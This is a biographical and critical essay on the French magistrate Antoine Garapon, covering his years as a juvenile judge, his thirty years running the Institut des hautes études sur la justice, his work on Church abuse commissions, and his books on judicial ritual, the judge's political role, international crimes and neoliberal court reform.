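# Antoine Garapon: magistrate, head of a justice institute, and writer on judging and digital justice

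## Training and years as a juvenile judge

Antoine Garapon (born 1952) is a retired French magistrate who judged children's cases in the 1980s, then ran a Paris institute for research on justice for thirty years and wrote many books about judging. He is known in debates about algorithms in court for *Justice digitale* (2018), a book he wrote with the philosopher Jean Lassègue about what happens to law when software does part of its work. He came to that subject in his mid-sixties. He first wrote about the ceremony of the trial, while working in a juvenile court, where there is very little ceremony.

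### What a juvenile judge does

Garapon was always a judge, though the French word *magistrat*, which is broader than the English "magistrate", also covers public prosecutors. Career judges and prosecutors train together and belong to one professional body. The Ministère de la Justice's *Guide de la justice des mineurs* (2022) explains that judges are called magistrates "of the seat" because they give their decisions sitting down, while prosecutors are called standing magistrates because they rise to speak. Prosecutors answer to a hierarchy headed by the minister of justice, but judges do not.

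The École nationale de la magistrature (ENM) in Bordeaux is the only school for judges and prosecutors of the ordinary courts, and its initial training is compulsory, according to Portail e-Justice européen's *Formation initiale des juges et des procureurs dans l'Union européenne*. Most entrants are admitted by competitive examination, many straight from university. According to the school's brochure, ENM (2026), those who pass now spend 31 months in salaried training, about 70 per cent of it on placements in a law firm, with the police, in a prison and, above all, in a court. The school assumes that its students already know the law and teaches them how to write a judgment, conduct an interview and preside over a hearing. At the end, students choose their first posts in order of rank. Juvenile judge is one of the eight jobs open to beginners, so a new magistrate may have to decide whether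 a child leaves home. Garapon was twenty-seven or twenty-eight when he started.

An ordinance of 2 February 1945 created the office of juvenile judge (*juge des enfants*) in France. Reformers had argued since the 1880s for a judge specialising in the young, partly on an American model. Much of the judicial world was sceptical, according to *Recherche sur les juges des enfants*, a historical study of the profession, and the post became secure only in 1951, when a new law made each juvenile court responsible for a whole *département*.

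A juvenile judge hears both child protection cases and criminal cases against minors. In a protection case, the judge asks whether a child's health, safety or morals are in danger, or whether the child's upbringing is seriously compromised. The child, the parents, a guardian or the prosecutor can bring the case, or the judge can open one unprompted. After any necessary inquiries into the family, the judge may place the child with a foster family or in an institution, but the preferred course, where possible, is to leave the child at home with help from a social worker. In criminal cases, the judge hears less serious offences alone. For more serious ones, the judge presides over a juvenile court, the *tribunal pour enfants*, with two lay assessors, who are citizens with an interest in young people. Minors over sixteen accused of the most serious crimes go before an assize court with a jury.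 These are the rules as revised by a recent code, but Garapon worked under the 1945 ordinance.

Juvenile judges do much of their work in their own offices, behind closed doors, in conversation with a young person and a family. In a full criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecutor asks for a penalty, the defence replies, and the judges withdraw to deliberate before announcing a decision. *Le juge des enfants en sursis*, by the sociologists Bastard and Mouhanna, draws on a study of some thirty juvenile judges across five court districts. It found that judges who had formed a view from the file sometimes changed it after talking to the family, and that they tried to win the family's agreement to whatever they ordered. They could revise an order as reports came in, whereas a judgment is usually final, and they gave little weight to the idea of a single correct decision. They also refused to use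 the scales that colleagues elsewhere in the courthouse were drawing up to get through cases faster. The fieldwork dates from almost twenty years after Garapon left the bench, so it only approximates his own working day, but it fits what he remembers of it.

### Law studies and a thesis on ritual

The main source for Garapon's early life is a single interview, which Fontainha and Correa (2014) published as *O Juiz e sua Sociologia* in the Brazilian law journal *Pensar*. They spoke with him over Skype for nearly two and a half hours in July 2013, and he checked and approved the interview before they translated it from French into Portuguese. They had prepared a list of dates and publications, but they wanted his own story of his life and did not press him on it. His account of the reasons for his choices, of the failed examination and of his examiners' remarks therefore rests on his own memory,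 decades after the events.

Garapon grew up in a family of literature teachers, the son of a Sorbonne professor, and moved to Paris at fourteen. He says he chose law partly to be different from his father and brothers and partly because he wanted a more active profession. This was just after 1968, when, as he recalls, the professions were political and people spoke of committed doctors, psychiatrists and judges. He joined the Socialist Party before its unification congress of 1971. He places himself on the Christian left, more interested in the Third World than in Marx, and says he was never much of an activist.

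Garapon took his first law degree at Sceaux, one of the earliest law faculties in the Paris suburbs, then went to the university of Paris II for a DEA, the postgraduate year that preceded a doctorate. He studied private law throughout and still defends the choice. He told his interviewers that public law tends to treat law as a way of rationalising state power, while private law treats it as a reference outside that power, which binds people whatever they want.

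Three professors shaped Garapon's DEA year: Henri Batiffol, who taught private international law, Gérard Cornu, who taught family law, and Jean Carbonnier. Garapon chose to work with Carbonnier, whom he admired as both a master of technical doctrine and the man who, in Garapon's words, introduced the sociology of law into France. He also thought that being a Protestant in a mostly Catholic country had given Carbonnier some distance from power. Carbonnier gave his students a lot of freedom, and Garapon wrote his dissertation, which he defended in June 1976, on the law of filiation (the legal tie between parent and child) in the works of the Provençal writer Marcel Pagnol.

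Straight afterwards he proposed a doctoral thesis on judicial ritual, and Carbonnier accepted at once. Garapon, who now calls the original idea a little naive, wanted to watch a French trial the way a European usually watches people in a distant society dance for rain. Such an observer records what the dancers wear, how they move and on which days they dance, without asking whether each has good reasons. Garapon would likewise watch the trial from outside, without reference to the law that the people in the room believed they were applying.

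His second step came from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who warned against assuming in advance that a practice is mere convention. Everyone around Garapon assumed that the courtroom's robes, set phrases and seating were folklore, mere decoration for the real work of applying rules. Garapon bet that they deserved the closest attention and that the official purpose could wait. He looked for the meaning of each element of the ritual, and only then read what others had written about it in legal history, philosophy and sociology.

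Garapon chose court ceremony as a subject before he ever sat as a judge, and before his military service in Mauritius, which he also credits for his interest in it. He failed the ENM entrance examination in 1975, on a technical civil-law question about people who manage someone else's affairs without being asked, and passed in 1976. The rules required him to do military service first. He spent fourteen months or a year and a half on the island (he has given both figures) and went to practically every religious festival he could, Hindu, Muslim and Buddhist. The stay deepened an interest that he had already presented to Carbonnier as a plan.

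At the ENM in Bordeaux he felt out of place and spent much of his time on the thesis. He finished it during his first judicial post and defended it in June 1982. The jury included the legal philosopher Michel Villey, the anthropologist of law Michel Alliot and Pierre Bellet, whom he describes as first president of the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court. Garapon recalls that when they first met, Bellet took him for a leftist and told him that people like him had no business in the magistracy. The subject of the thesis won Bellet over, and they stayed on good terms until Bellet's death. The thesis received the Paris II prize for 1982. He published it as a book in 1985, but it failed so badly that the remaining copies were eventually destroyed. It found readers only when he republished it in 1997 as *Bien juger*.

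### Valenciennes and Créteil

Garapon was first posted to Valenciennes, in the industrial north, and then to Créteil, on the south-eastern edge of Paris. CCCB's *Antoine Garapon* (2011), a biographical note from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, dates these posts to 1980–1982 and 1983–1990. When Fontainha said in their interview that Garapon had stayed at Valenciennes until 1983, he did not correct the date, so the sources differ by a year at most. Early in the interview, Garapon speaks of twelve years as a juvenile judge. He later explains that this means ten years on the bench, which matches the CCCB dates, plus two years of traineeship, part of them with a juvenile judge. Other short biographies are vaguer; Criminal Justice Network's *Antoine Garapon*, for example, gives only "many years".

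Garapon stayed in juvenile justice by choice. He says it was the most intelligent branch of the courts in the 1980s, where a judge could try things out. Judges could fight against locking up minors and refuse to take children from their families merely because the families were poor. They drew on the social sciences and on psychoanalysis, which at the time still carried hopes of emancipation. He concedes that this enthusiastic description may be less true today, and he offers no figures or cases from his own courts to support it.

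Garapon says that juvenile justice calls for grave decisions that the law cannot justify, and that the judge has to justify them by social, psychological and family considerations and by a sense of what the moment requires. The structure of the job supports a modest reading of this remark, in which the judge stays within the law but finds no answer there to the hardest part of the question. The law allows the judge to step in when a child is in danger and lists the measures available, but it cannot settle whether a particular boy will do better at home with a social worker or in a foster family. Taken literally, the remark would put the judge above the law, and juvenile judges of Garapon's generation did have something of that reputation. Bastard and Mouhanna report that the older judges were said to take liberties with the legal texts when an educational solution was at stake, whereas the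 judges they met rejected any decision outside the law.

Garapon also draws a darker lesson from those years. He describes himself as a sheltered young man from the middle class who discovered real life as a juvenile judge. He says he encountered evil there, and gives the example of a mother who destroys her own children. Something in such a case remained incomprehensible to him, and he thinks any reflection on justice has to start from that. It is much easier, he says, to speak in an enlightened way about procedure and the exchange of rational arguments. A scholar who knows the courts only from books will miss passion, violence and whatever in people's conduct resists explanation. Scholars might answer that a judge sees only families in which something has gone badly wrong, and that ten years of such cases can distort a view of society as easily as reading only books can. The interviewers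 did not raise this objection.

### Leaving the bench

After Garapon defended his thesis, Carbonnier and another member of the jury, François Terré, asked him to take over Carbonnier's postgraduate course in the sociology of law at Paris II. He taught Weber, Durkheim and Bourdieu there for three years while still sitting as a judge. He then had to stop because he had not passed the *agrégation*, the national competition for professorships. "Unfortunately, or fortunately," he says, since it left him free for other things.

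In 1990 the prime minister, Michel Rocard, wanted an institute that would bring judges and universities closer together. Garapon, who knew the courts and had some sociology and anthropology, was chosen to create it, and it became the Institut des hautes études sur la justice (IHEJ). He dates the start to 1990, but Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Antoine Garapon* gives 1991 as the year he joined as secretary-general. According to CCCB, he also taught at the ENM from 1990 to 2001. His interview with Fontainha doesn't confirm those dates, because when asked whether he had gone on to teach at the school, he talked about Paris II.

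Garapon says he moved away from judging because France separates scholars too sharply from people who act, and both suffer for it. He traces this conviction to Bordeaux, where he wrote a thesis while training as a judge. The writers he most admires, including Montaigne, Montesquieu and Tocqueville, all had a public life. He does not seem to have tired of judging, since he calls the work fascinating and speaks warmly of the colleagues who taught it to him. He also stayed involved in the field, joining the board of the Olga Spitzer Association, which runs institutions for children and adolescents in difficulty, in 1993.

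The argument that thinking about justice requires direct experience of judging fits a little awkwardly with what Garapon did next. He stopped judging at about thirty-eight and spent the next three decades writing about judges, relying on experience he was no longer adding to. Garapon replies that he gave up judging but not the magistracy, to which he still feels he belongs. In 2019, when he sat on the commission investigating sexual abuse in the French Catholic Church, the first word after his name in CIASE's *Antoine Garapon* (2019) was still "Magistrat".

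## Thirty years at the IHEJ and on France Culture

### A private association chaired by the highest courts

Garapon remembers the IHEJ as something the prime minister wanted. The Ministère de la Justice's *Mission sur la structuration des fonctions de recherche et d'études prospectives* (2020), a review that the inspector-general Sonya Djemni-Wagner wrote after hearing more than eighty people, traces the institute to the ENM, where Garapon was a lecturer and Hubert Dalle was director. The two men founded it with the backing of Robert Badinter, who had steered the abolition of the death penalty through parliament as minister of justice in 1981 and by 1990 presided over the Constitutional Council. The two accounts are compatible, since the prime minister may have wanted an institute that Garapon and Dalle were already planning. The founding assembly met on 27 December 1990, which probably explains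 why some biographies start Garapon's tenure in 1990 and others in 1991.

The founders set up the institute as an association under the law of 1901, the form most French clubs and charities use, rather than putting it inside the school or the ministry or making it a public body. According to Djemni-Wagner, they wanted independence from the institutions so that they could think freely about a subject few people had explored.

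The IHEJ was a private association with no authority of its own, but the ministers of justice, research and education sat on its board by right, along with the heads of the highest courts, the ENM, the national research centre (CNRS) and the national councils of lawyers and notaries. The statutes required only that the board elect a chair from among its members, but by custom the chair passed about every three years between the heads of four courts: the Constitutional Council, the Cour de cassation, the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court) and the Cour des comptes, which audits public money. Badinter was chair in 1993–1994. IHEJ's *Rapport d'activités 2021* also lists Jean-Marc Sauvé of the Conseil d'État among the former chairs. Garapon later served under him on the commission on abuse in the Church.

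The institute was much less independent financially. The ministry seconded Garapon to the IHEJ and paid his salary, at a cost of 134,000 euros according to the 2019 accounts. The ENM lent the institute its premises, which covered less than a hundred square metres on two floors of the school's Paris branch.

### Seminars, themes and a minister's request

The institute opened at a time when French judges were becoming political figures. Criminal cases over money and politics multiplied in the 1990s, in a country whose republican tradition had kept judges well away from politics, and people began to argue about what judges were for. The philosopher Paul Ricœur, who saw the judge as a third party with a major part in political and social life, gave the opening lecture of the institute's seminar on the philosophy of law. Jacques Derrida, Gilles Deleuze and René Girard also came. The aim was to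 make judges fully aware of how important their role was, and to explain the courts to everyone else. In the mid-1990s the institute also held regular seminars on the use of criminal law against public bodies for prefects and sub-prefects, who represent the state locally.

The war in Yugoslavia gave the institute a second theme, international criminal justice. In May 1993, the United Nations set up a tribunal for the crimes committed there. At the time, France was still trying people for crimes committed during the Second World War, with the trial of Klaus Barbie in 1987 and that of Maurice Papon from 1997. International criminal justice became the institute's most durable subject and was still one of its main programmes in 2021, when the IHEJ co-organised a seminar on filmed trials and invited an artist who had made a film from the trial of Radovan Karadžić.

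The institute then took up terrorism, transitional justice (how societies deal with mass violence once it is over), business and financial justice, and digital technology. It tried to reach each subject before others did, and organised its work by programme rather than by academic discipline. It had little hierarchy, hosted many foreign judges and scholars, and presented its work through exhibitions, radio and e-books as well as reports. From 2009 it also ran Convention.s, a programme on law and globalisation, with the foreign ministry. Lawyers, diplomats and company counsel met there to discuss subjects such as the reach of American law outside the United States.

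The institute's work closest to government began with a letter of 13 December 2012 from Christiane Taubira, then minister of justice, who wanted research on which to base a broad reform of the courts called "Justice du 21e siècle". She asked the institute how the judge's role was changing and which matters judges should deal with, and requested recommendations. Garapon led the working group with Sylvie Perdriolle, a magistrate who joined the institute for the purpose, and Boris Bernabé, a law professor. They held interviews and seminars through 2012 and 2013, and later turned their report into a book, *La prudence et l'autorité*. Three official working groups then built on their work, one of them chaired by the judge Pierre Delmas-Goyon. Djemni-Wagner says that many magistrates still used the work as an intellectual reference in 2020, and cites it as an example of the collaboration the ministry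 should seek more often.

### The 2020 report

By the autumn of 2020 the institute could no longer cover its costs, and Garapon had given up the post of secretary-general. On 7 October the minister of justice and Laurent Fabius, who chaired both the Constitutional Council and the IHEJ, gave Djemni-Wagner until the end of November to work out how to bring the institute together with the Mission de recherche droit et justice. The ministry and the CNRS had created the Mission in 1994 to fund academic research on law.

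Djemni-Wagner praises the institute's ideas. The people she interviewed called the institute a scout, a discoverer of fields and "poil à gratter" (itching powder). Several researchers told her that universities had been slow to study the courts except through legal doctrine, and that the IHEJ had given them something to compete with. She thinks it helped that Garapon was a magistrate, because he understood the profession from within and could say things to it that an outsider could not. She also writes that his work and the institute's had become impossible to tell apart, though she names colleagues who contributed a great deal, such as Denis Salas and Thierry Pech.

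Her account of the organisation is much harsher. It had four employees, all part-time, on contracts that seemed to understate their hours. For years it had paid such staff fees instead of salaries, and gave them contracts only in 2018, because the head of the Cour des comptes insisted. Annual subsidies fell 29 per cent, from 263,242 euros in 2013 to 186,136 in a year she does not specify. The decline paused only when the justice ministry doubled its grant to 100,000 euros a year, under a three-year agreement due to expire at the end of 2020.

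New projects did not solve the problem, because partners paid what they thought a project would cost but nothing towards the institute's permanent staff and general expenses. The treasurer gave this as the main reason costs rose in 2019, when the institute ran a deficit of 26,870 euros. As an association, the IHEJ could also raise money from its members, but it had fewer than twenty, compared with over 300 at the French association for the history of justice, and seems never to have looked for more.

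Djemni-Wagner suspects that the institute had money trouble because possible funders, starting with the ministry, "rightly or wrongly" did not see enough use in what it produced. She lists several missed chances to change that. In the early 2000s the office of the minister, Dominique Perben, wanted short notes summarising what was known on a given question, but the arrangement came to nothing. The institute twice planned courses on justice for professionals and public officials, and the second attempt failed after the change of government in May 2002. It also had no organised links with the courts at any level, so she wonders how far its ideas reached working judges.

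Some of the report's criticism is a little unfair, and the ministry that received it was also involved in the events it covered. Garapon and Dalle had set out to keep their distance from the ministry, so the distance the inspector found was deliberate. She also concedes that the ministry was poorly organised to use research, whether from the IHEJ or from the Mission. The membership figure is harder to excuse, because the institute wanted to change how magistrates understood their work and occupied a building where they came for training, yet it hardly tried to sign them up.

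### Merger and a new name

Garapon worked for the institute unpaid until September 2020, a contribution that the report values at 70,000 euros. The biographical note to his 2021 interview with the news site JusticeInfo, *The Church says it's ready to repair, so we must believe it!*, dates the start of his tenure to 2004, but the founding documents and the ministry's report make that date very unlikely.

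The merger was an old idea. In 1997 the IHEJ was negotiating with the Council of Europe over a database comparing the activity of courts, while the Mission was setting up research on justice budgets in Europe, and for months neither knew of the other's project. The head of the Cour des comptes, who then chaired the IHEJ, proposed merging the two. A hasty second attempt began in 2019, after the prime minister told ministries to justify keeping any body with fewer than a hundred staff. It stalled once the ministry decided to keep the Mission.

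In 2020 the Mission's scientific council still feared a conflict of interest if the same body funded research and produced it. People at the IHEJ, who did not see themselves as running a research centre, were also still worried about heavy management and too much academic caution. Djemni-Wagner recommended dissolving the association and creating one institute as a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a public body that several partners run under a contract. She wanted to keep the rotating chair and, as far as possible, the IHEJ's name, because she thought it had value as a brand.

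Delmas-Goyon took over as secretary-general, and the IHEJ spent most of 2021 preparing for the merger and starting an inventory of its archives. The new body opened in 2022 as the Institut des études et de la recherche sur le droit et la justice. Its members adopted the name Institut Robert Badinter on 30 June 2025, after Badinter's death, and a ministerial order confirmed it on 25 September, two weeks before his induction into the Panthéon.

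The successor, the Institut Robert Badinter, is much larger. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* lists 23 staff and 17 member institutions, including the four high courts, which now take turns chairing it for two years each. Christophe Soulard, first president of the Cour de cassation, is chair for 2025 and 2026. The 2025 budget set spending at 1.99 million euros and income at 1.66 million, about 72 per cent of it from the justice ministry's operating grant, and Soulard expects money to be tighter. Much of the institute's work follows the Mission's model, in which academics submit projects and a scientific council chooses among them. It took seven out of 32 in 2025. The institute also continues the IHEJ's practice of holding public debates, such as a lecture series on justice and democracy at the Cour de cassation, and two former IHEJ staff work there, Harold Épineuse, now deputy director, and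 Joël Hubrecht. It has the steady funding and formal ties to the courts that Garapon's institute lacked, but it also depends on the ministry in a way that he and Dalle had tried to avoid, at least on paper.

### Radio, *Esprit* and a book series

Garapon presented a weekly programme about law on France Culture, the public radio station for culture and ideas, first under the title *Le Bien commun* ("the common good") and later as *Esprit de justice*. The dates of the two programmes are uncertain. CIASE in 2019 and Djemni-Wagner in November 2020 both described him as a current presenter, but neither gives a title or a starting date. Djemni-Wagner credits his radio work and essays with giving the IHEJ a media presence that no comparable body had.

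A broadcast from March 2013 gives an idea of the programme's range. Garapon's guest was Bernard Harcourt, an American legal scholar who had recently edited, with the criminologist Fabienne Brion, a course on confession that Michel Foucault gave at Louvain in 1981. Foucault began the course with a nineteenth-century psychiatrist who held a patient under a cold shower until he agreed that he was mad. Foucault asked why the doctor, who already had his diagnosis, needed the patient to say it. He also asked why courts still seek a confession when they have other proof, and he traced the practice from ancient Greece through Christian penance to modern criminal justice. Any judge who has questioned a defendant will recognise this philosophical problem. Ricœur's seminar had brought philosophy to magistrates in much the same way, though to a far smaller audience.

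Garapon's second platform was *Esprit*, a monthly review of ideas with roots in the Christian left, which he had identified with as a student. He was its joint editor by 2019, but the connection goes back to the institute's first years, when Olivier Mongin edited the review and the two organisations held joint seminars. In January 2021 they were still running a seminar with the ENM, on the theme of urgency.

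The institute relied on *Esprit* partly because its own journals failed. It launched the *Cahiers de l'IHEJ* and then, with the publisher Dalloz, a review called *Justice*, but neither lasted more than two or three years, which Djemni-Wagner regrets. *Esprit* gave the institute intellectual weight, but as a general review it made the courts less visible than a specialist one would have, and it left the institute without a publication of record. Garapon also edits Le Bien commun, a series at the publisher Michalon that shares its name with the radio programme and consists largely of short introductions to thinkers on law and politics.

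### The two Church commissions

In 2018 the French bishops and religious orders set up an independent commission on sexual abuse in the Catholic Church (CIASE), chaired by Sauvé. Garapon was a member until its work ended in 2021. He and Alice Casagrande, a specialist in preventing abuse, led the working group on victims, one of the commission's four groups.

In *The Church says it's ready to repair, so we must believe it!* he recalls that victims were suspicious at first, because they felt the bishops had strung them along and expected no better from a new commission. The commission took some months to gain their trust, then formed a "mirror group" of victims with differing attitudes to the Church and shared all its decisions and analyses with them. He and his colleagues also compiled a book of testimony, *From Victims to Witnesses*. He had handled many cases of suspected abuse as a juvenile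 judge, and he says that at CIASE he met "the same people again, but 50 years later".

The commission estimated in 2021 that priests and other people connected with the Church had abused some 330,000 children over seventy years. The Church responded by creating two bodies for reparations. On 19 November 2021 the conference of religious orders, Corref, appointed Garapon to chair the one for victims of abuse within the orders and asked him to build it from scratch. Its remit includes people abused as children and adults whom a member of an order had brought under his control. More than forty requests arrived in the first ten days. Some wanted money, while others asked to meet representatives of the institution face to face or to have their names entered in an official register.

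Marie Derain de Vaucresson, a specialist in children's rights, took charge of the bishops' own body, INIRR. According to *About 2,000 church sex abuse victims have come forward for reparations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, INIRR stopped taking new cases on 31 August 2026, after awarding an average of 36,892 euros to those who completed the process. It will support victims until the end of 2027, and a permanent body is to replace it. That timetable applies only to INIRR, so it does not show whether the commission for the religious orders is still accepting cases, or whether Garapon, now in his seventies, still chairs it.

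## What his books say about judging

### Ceremony

Garapon's book on judicial ritual, *Bien juger* ("Judging Well", 1997), first came out as *L'âne portant des reliques* ("the donkey carrying relics"), and he suspects that the puzzling title contributed to that edition's failure. It comes from a La Fontaine fable in which a donkey carrying holy relics sees people bow and believes they are bowing to him. The moral is that when a magistrate is ignorant, people salute the robe.

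Garapon denies that there is any "pure" judgment, unaffected by the room, the clothes or the time of day. Lawyers tend to picture a judgment as a piece of reasoning, in which a judge finds the facts, takes the rule and draws the conclusion. According to the summary of Garapon's 2001 edition, judging is an event before it is a moral faculty, and he thinks people had a ritual for it before they had laws or courthouses.

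Each part of the ceremony has a purpose. The courtroom keeps people apart. In a lecture summarised in Académie de Normandie's *Impossible justice ?* (2021), Garapon described opponents appearing face to face while the judge, a third party, stands back from both. The set order of speech lets them give contradictory accounts of the same events and still produce a story that a court can judge. The robe, as in the fable, draws attention to the office rather than the wearer. In *Entre procédure et vertu, la prudence*, an essay from the mid-1990s, Garapon writes that judges must likewise keep giving up the self and disappear behind the function.

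Garapon also thinks a trial has to end, and that nothing is more foreign to justice than the endless postponement in Kafka's *The Trial*. Someone can always raise another objection, so at some point the judge has to stop the argument and take a side. Judges keep to the ritual even when they deliberate in private, where no outsider can check. By custom, the youngest gives an opinion first and the presiding judge speaks last.

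Garapon acknowledges that courtroom ceremony can harm the accused, who does not know how to stand, cannot follow the legal language, and after 48 hours in police custody has had no chance to shave or change clothes. Such a person looks incompetent and therefore guilty, and the judge has to fight that impression every time. A court also sees a man differently if he walks in free two months after the offence than if he is brought from a cell after two days. A prosecutor chooses between the two, and may be thinking mainly about how full the court's schedule is that day.

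Reformers in the movement for informal justice wanted to solve the problem by abandoning the courtroom and its procedures. Garapon answers that ritual oppresses people but its absence oppresses them more, because a judge without ritual tries, in the name of authenticity, to reform the person's inner self. He credits Michel Foucault with seeing this. Garapon doesn't compare how people fare under each system, and his argument is hard to reconcile with his praise for juvenile justice, where a judge in an ordinary office asks about a family's whole life and tries to change it. A court could also remedy some of the harm he describes while keeping its robes and rituals, for example by lending a man a razor and a clean shirt.

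Garapon points out that judges make most decisions without the courtroom ceremony. Working alone and in a hurry, sometimes over the telephone, they lock people up before trial, hand down minor sentences and make temporary custody orders. Temporary orders also tend to last. He cites the sociologist Irène Théry, who found that the initial arrangements in divorce cases have a good chance of surviving to the end. He thinks the ethics of judging should begin with these hurried decisions.

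The same essay supports the modest reading of his remark that a juvenile judge makes decisions the law cannot justify. He writes that imprisoning someone, removing a child or evicting a family usually raises no legal difficulty, and that judges would be relieved to find one.

### Judges as guardians of promises

In *Le gardien des promesses* (1996), for which Ricœur wrote the preface, Garapon tried to explain why French courts were gaining power over politics. Ideology could explain the actions of the "red judges" of the 1970s, members of the left-wing magistrates' union Syndicat de la magistrature who wanted to change society through the courts. But Garapon told Fontainha and Correa that the judges who pursued corrupt politicians in the 1990s leaned further to the right and were less attached to any model of society. He calls their outlook that of the *justicier*, the righter of wrongs,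 and admits that the word is a little pejorative.

Garapon looked outside the courts for the cause of judges' growing role. People in a democracy no longer have tradition to tell them how to live together, so they take more and more of their disagreements to a judge. Judges must also rule on hard questions that politicians can put off. In Garapon's example, the French legislature delayed for ten years on bioethics, while the courts had to rule on the cases brought to them and take the criticism. Likewise, a family judge must decide where a child will live even when the evidence is thin.

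On this account, judges gain power because other institutions have lost authority or failed to use it. That is why Odile Jacob's summary of the book calls the growth of judicial power "more worrying than exciting". That growth is a sign of a discredited state and of weakening ties between citizens, who then expect the courts to settle morals and save the people. Garapon thinks the courts cannot do this. He gives the judge the narrower task of holding the republic to the promises in its own laws without taking the politicians' place. In the interview he describes this judge as a defender of fundamental rights, minorities and human dignity.

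Promises of this kind are vague, so a judge who enforces dignity or equality has to decide what they require, which can look a lot like making policy. Garapon's own example shows how close the two are. He praises French family judges for being ahead of society and credits them with inventing shared custody. That may well have been good for children, but it was a change in family policy made by judges.

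### France and America

Garapon compared French and American courts in *Bien juger*. In 2003 he and Ioannis Papadopoulos, a legal scholar who had studied law in Greece, France and the United States, devoted a whole book to the comparison, *Juger en Amérique et en France*. Stephen Breyer, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote the preface. The book appeared when some people in France feared that their courts were becoming like American ones and others complained that French courts had stopped changing.

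Papadopoulos (2004), in *Introduction to comparative legal cultures*, a talk presenting the book, says that French and American lawyers often misunderstand each other because they think they are talking about the same things. Both talk about proof, for example, but they use different standards. A French judge has to reach an *intime conviction*, an inner certainty, in every kind of case, because the truth is supposed to be single. American courts use three standards, depending on what is at stake, and the strictest, proof beyond reasonable doubt, applies to criminal trials. A criminal jury could therefore acquit O. J. Simpson of murder and a civil court could still find him liable for the deaths, which Papadopoulos calls "intellectual heresy for France".

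French and American judgments differ as much. Papadopoulos describes a ruling of the Cour de cassation as a single sentence that runs from the statute through the facts to the conclusion, as if the judge were doing mathematics. The ruling doesn't name its author or record any disagreement. An American judge signs a long opinion, often written in the first person, and colleagues who disagree publish a dissent. One reason for the difference is that American jurors don't explain their verdicts, so the judge has to explain a great deal.

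The French, on this view, are so wary of division that they prefer to give two conflicting jobs to one person or institution. The Conseil d'État advises the government and also judges it. An investigating judge gathers the evidence and makes decisions on it, and a juvenile judge, as Garapon once was, both protects and punishes.

The contrast is useful, though it takes the style of French judgments too much at face value. In his essay on prudence, Garapon reports that judges at the Cour de cassation draft two rulings, one quashing the decision under appeal and one upholding it. So French judges do consider the opposite answer, but they do it in private and publish only the ruling they adopt. In 2019, after the book came out, the court also gave up the single-sentence form and began to write in ordinary paragraphs.

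The book's historical explanation is less convincing. Garapon and Papadopoulos connect the French pursuit of one official truth with Catholicism and the American reliance on procedure with Protestantism. But Papadopoulos also says that after trial by ordeal ended, the task of declaring the truth passed to the judge on the Continent and to the jury in the common law world. The Church withdrew its priests from ordeals in 1215, three centuries before Protestantism began, so Protestantism cannot have started the difference, though it may have deepened it.

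### Crimes that no sentence can match

Garapon complains in the prudence essay that lawyers worry a great deal about convicting the innocent but hardly ever about how much to punish the guilty. No argument can prove that a crime deserves six years in prison rather than four. Some countries had therefore adopted sentencing guidelines, and courts were using compensation tables that computers had made more powerful. Even a table does not help after a genocide, because no sentence comes close to matching the gravity of the crime.

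Garapon took up that problem in 2002 in *Des crimes qu'on ne peut ni punir ni pardonner* ("crimes that can be neither punished nor forgiven"). The title echoes Hannah Arendt, who wrote in *The Human Condition* that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish. The Portuguese edition, *Crimes que não se podem punir nem perdoar* (Garapon, 2004), begins with the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials and the revival of international justice after the Cold War. Garapon distinguishes crimes against humanity, which he describes as a collapse of the legal community, from war crimes and terrorist attacks. An ordinary thief breaks a law that still binds everyone else, but a state that sets out to exterminate some of its own people has destroyed the community in which its law had meaning.

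Garapon concludes that a court should judge such crimes without necessarily punishing them. It can establish the facts and formally recognise the victims in law. It can also bring victims and perpetrators together before a third party, and so mark the start of a new political relationship. This applies his theory of ritual on a larger scale, since most of the good comes from the hearing rather than the sentence. A year earlier, in *Et ce sera justice*, written with the philosopher Frédéric Gros and Thierry Pech, he had made a related argument about ordinary crime, that a just sentence restores bonds between people.

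Opponents of international tribunals call them victors' justice, because the winners of a war usually decide who goes on trial. In a chapter on this objection, Garapon accepts that a universal justice will always be unfinished, and criticises those who dream of a higher court but forget that human beings live in political communities. He also asks whether an official account of the past will unite a country or divide it further. This matters to anyone who wants trials to found a new democracy, because an account that half the country rejects could do more harm than a prison sentence.

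In 2008 Garapon wrote about lawsuits over colonisation, slavery and the Holocaust in *Peut-on réparer l'histoire ?* ("can history be repaired?"). The legal philosopher Benoît Frydman reviewed the book critically, and in *La justice mondiale peut-elle être civile ?* (2008) he asked whether civil suits across borders are a useful way to fight impunity for crimes against humanity, past and present. The question matters for Garapon's position because a civil claim against a state or a company is one of the few tools left to a court that is to judge without punishing.

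By the 2020s Garapon was applying the same ideas to sexual abuse. In October 2021, two days after the commission on abuse in the Church delivered its report, he gave the lecture that the Académie de Normandie summarised. He quoted a victim of a priest who had called the experience "unthinkable", and survivors of the Nazi camps had used similar words. In *Other forms of justice*, an article in *Esprit*, Garapon (2024) writes that people want justice but want even more to have their lives repaired, most of all when they have suffered incest or a crime against humanity. He writes that restorative and transitional justice can help to rebuild a common world, and compares them to a secular redemption.

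That is quite a change from the 1990s. In the prudence essay, he contrasted justice, which tries to give the equivalent of what was taken, with charity, which gives more than is owed. He also told judges to stop hoping for a "total" justice that would repair everything. Redemption is much closer to charity. He might reply that in 2024 he was writing about places where ordinary justice has already failed. That reply is plausible for old cases in the Church, where the abuser was often dead or it was too late to prosecute. It is less convincing for incest in general, because a court can try a living father, and some victims will want a trial.

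### Courts under performance targets

In 2010 Garapon published a book on management, *La Raison du moindre État*, which the publisher calls *Neoliberal Justice* in English. It deals with several French reforms that many people had denounced one at a time. They included performance indicators, merit pay for judges, a French version of the guilty plea, minimum sentences, and continued detention for offenders who had served their sentences but were judged dangerous. Garapon thinks the reforms belong together. He borrows Foucault's idea of *gouvernementalité*, the study of how people are steered rather than what they are told to believe, and argues that economics has become the test of truth for everything, including law.

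Garapon does not think anyone can dismiss neoliberalism as a new totalitarianism, because it opposes totalitarianism and rests on an idea of freedom that most people share, in which each person manages his or her own life. The guilty plea fits that idea well, since a defendant weighs the options and takes a deal. Garapon objects that this freedom leaves out the hard part of democracy, which is deciding things together.

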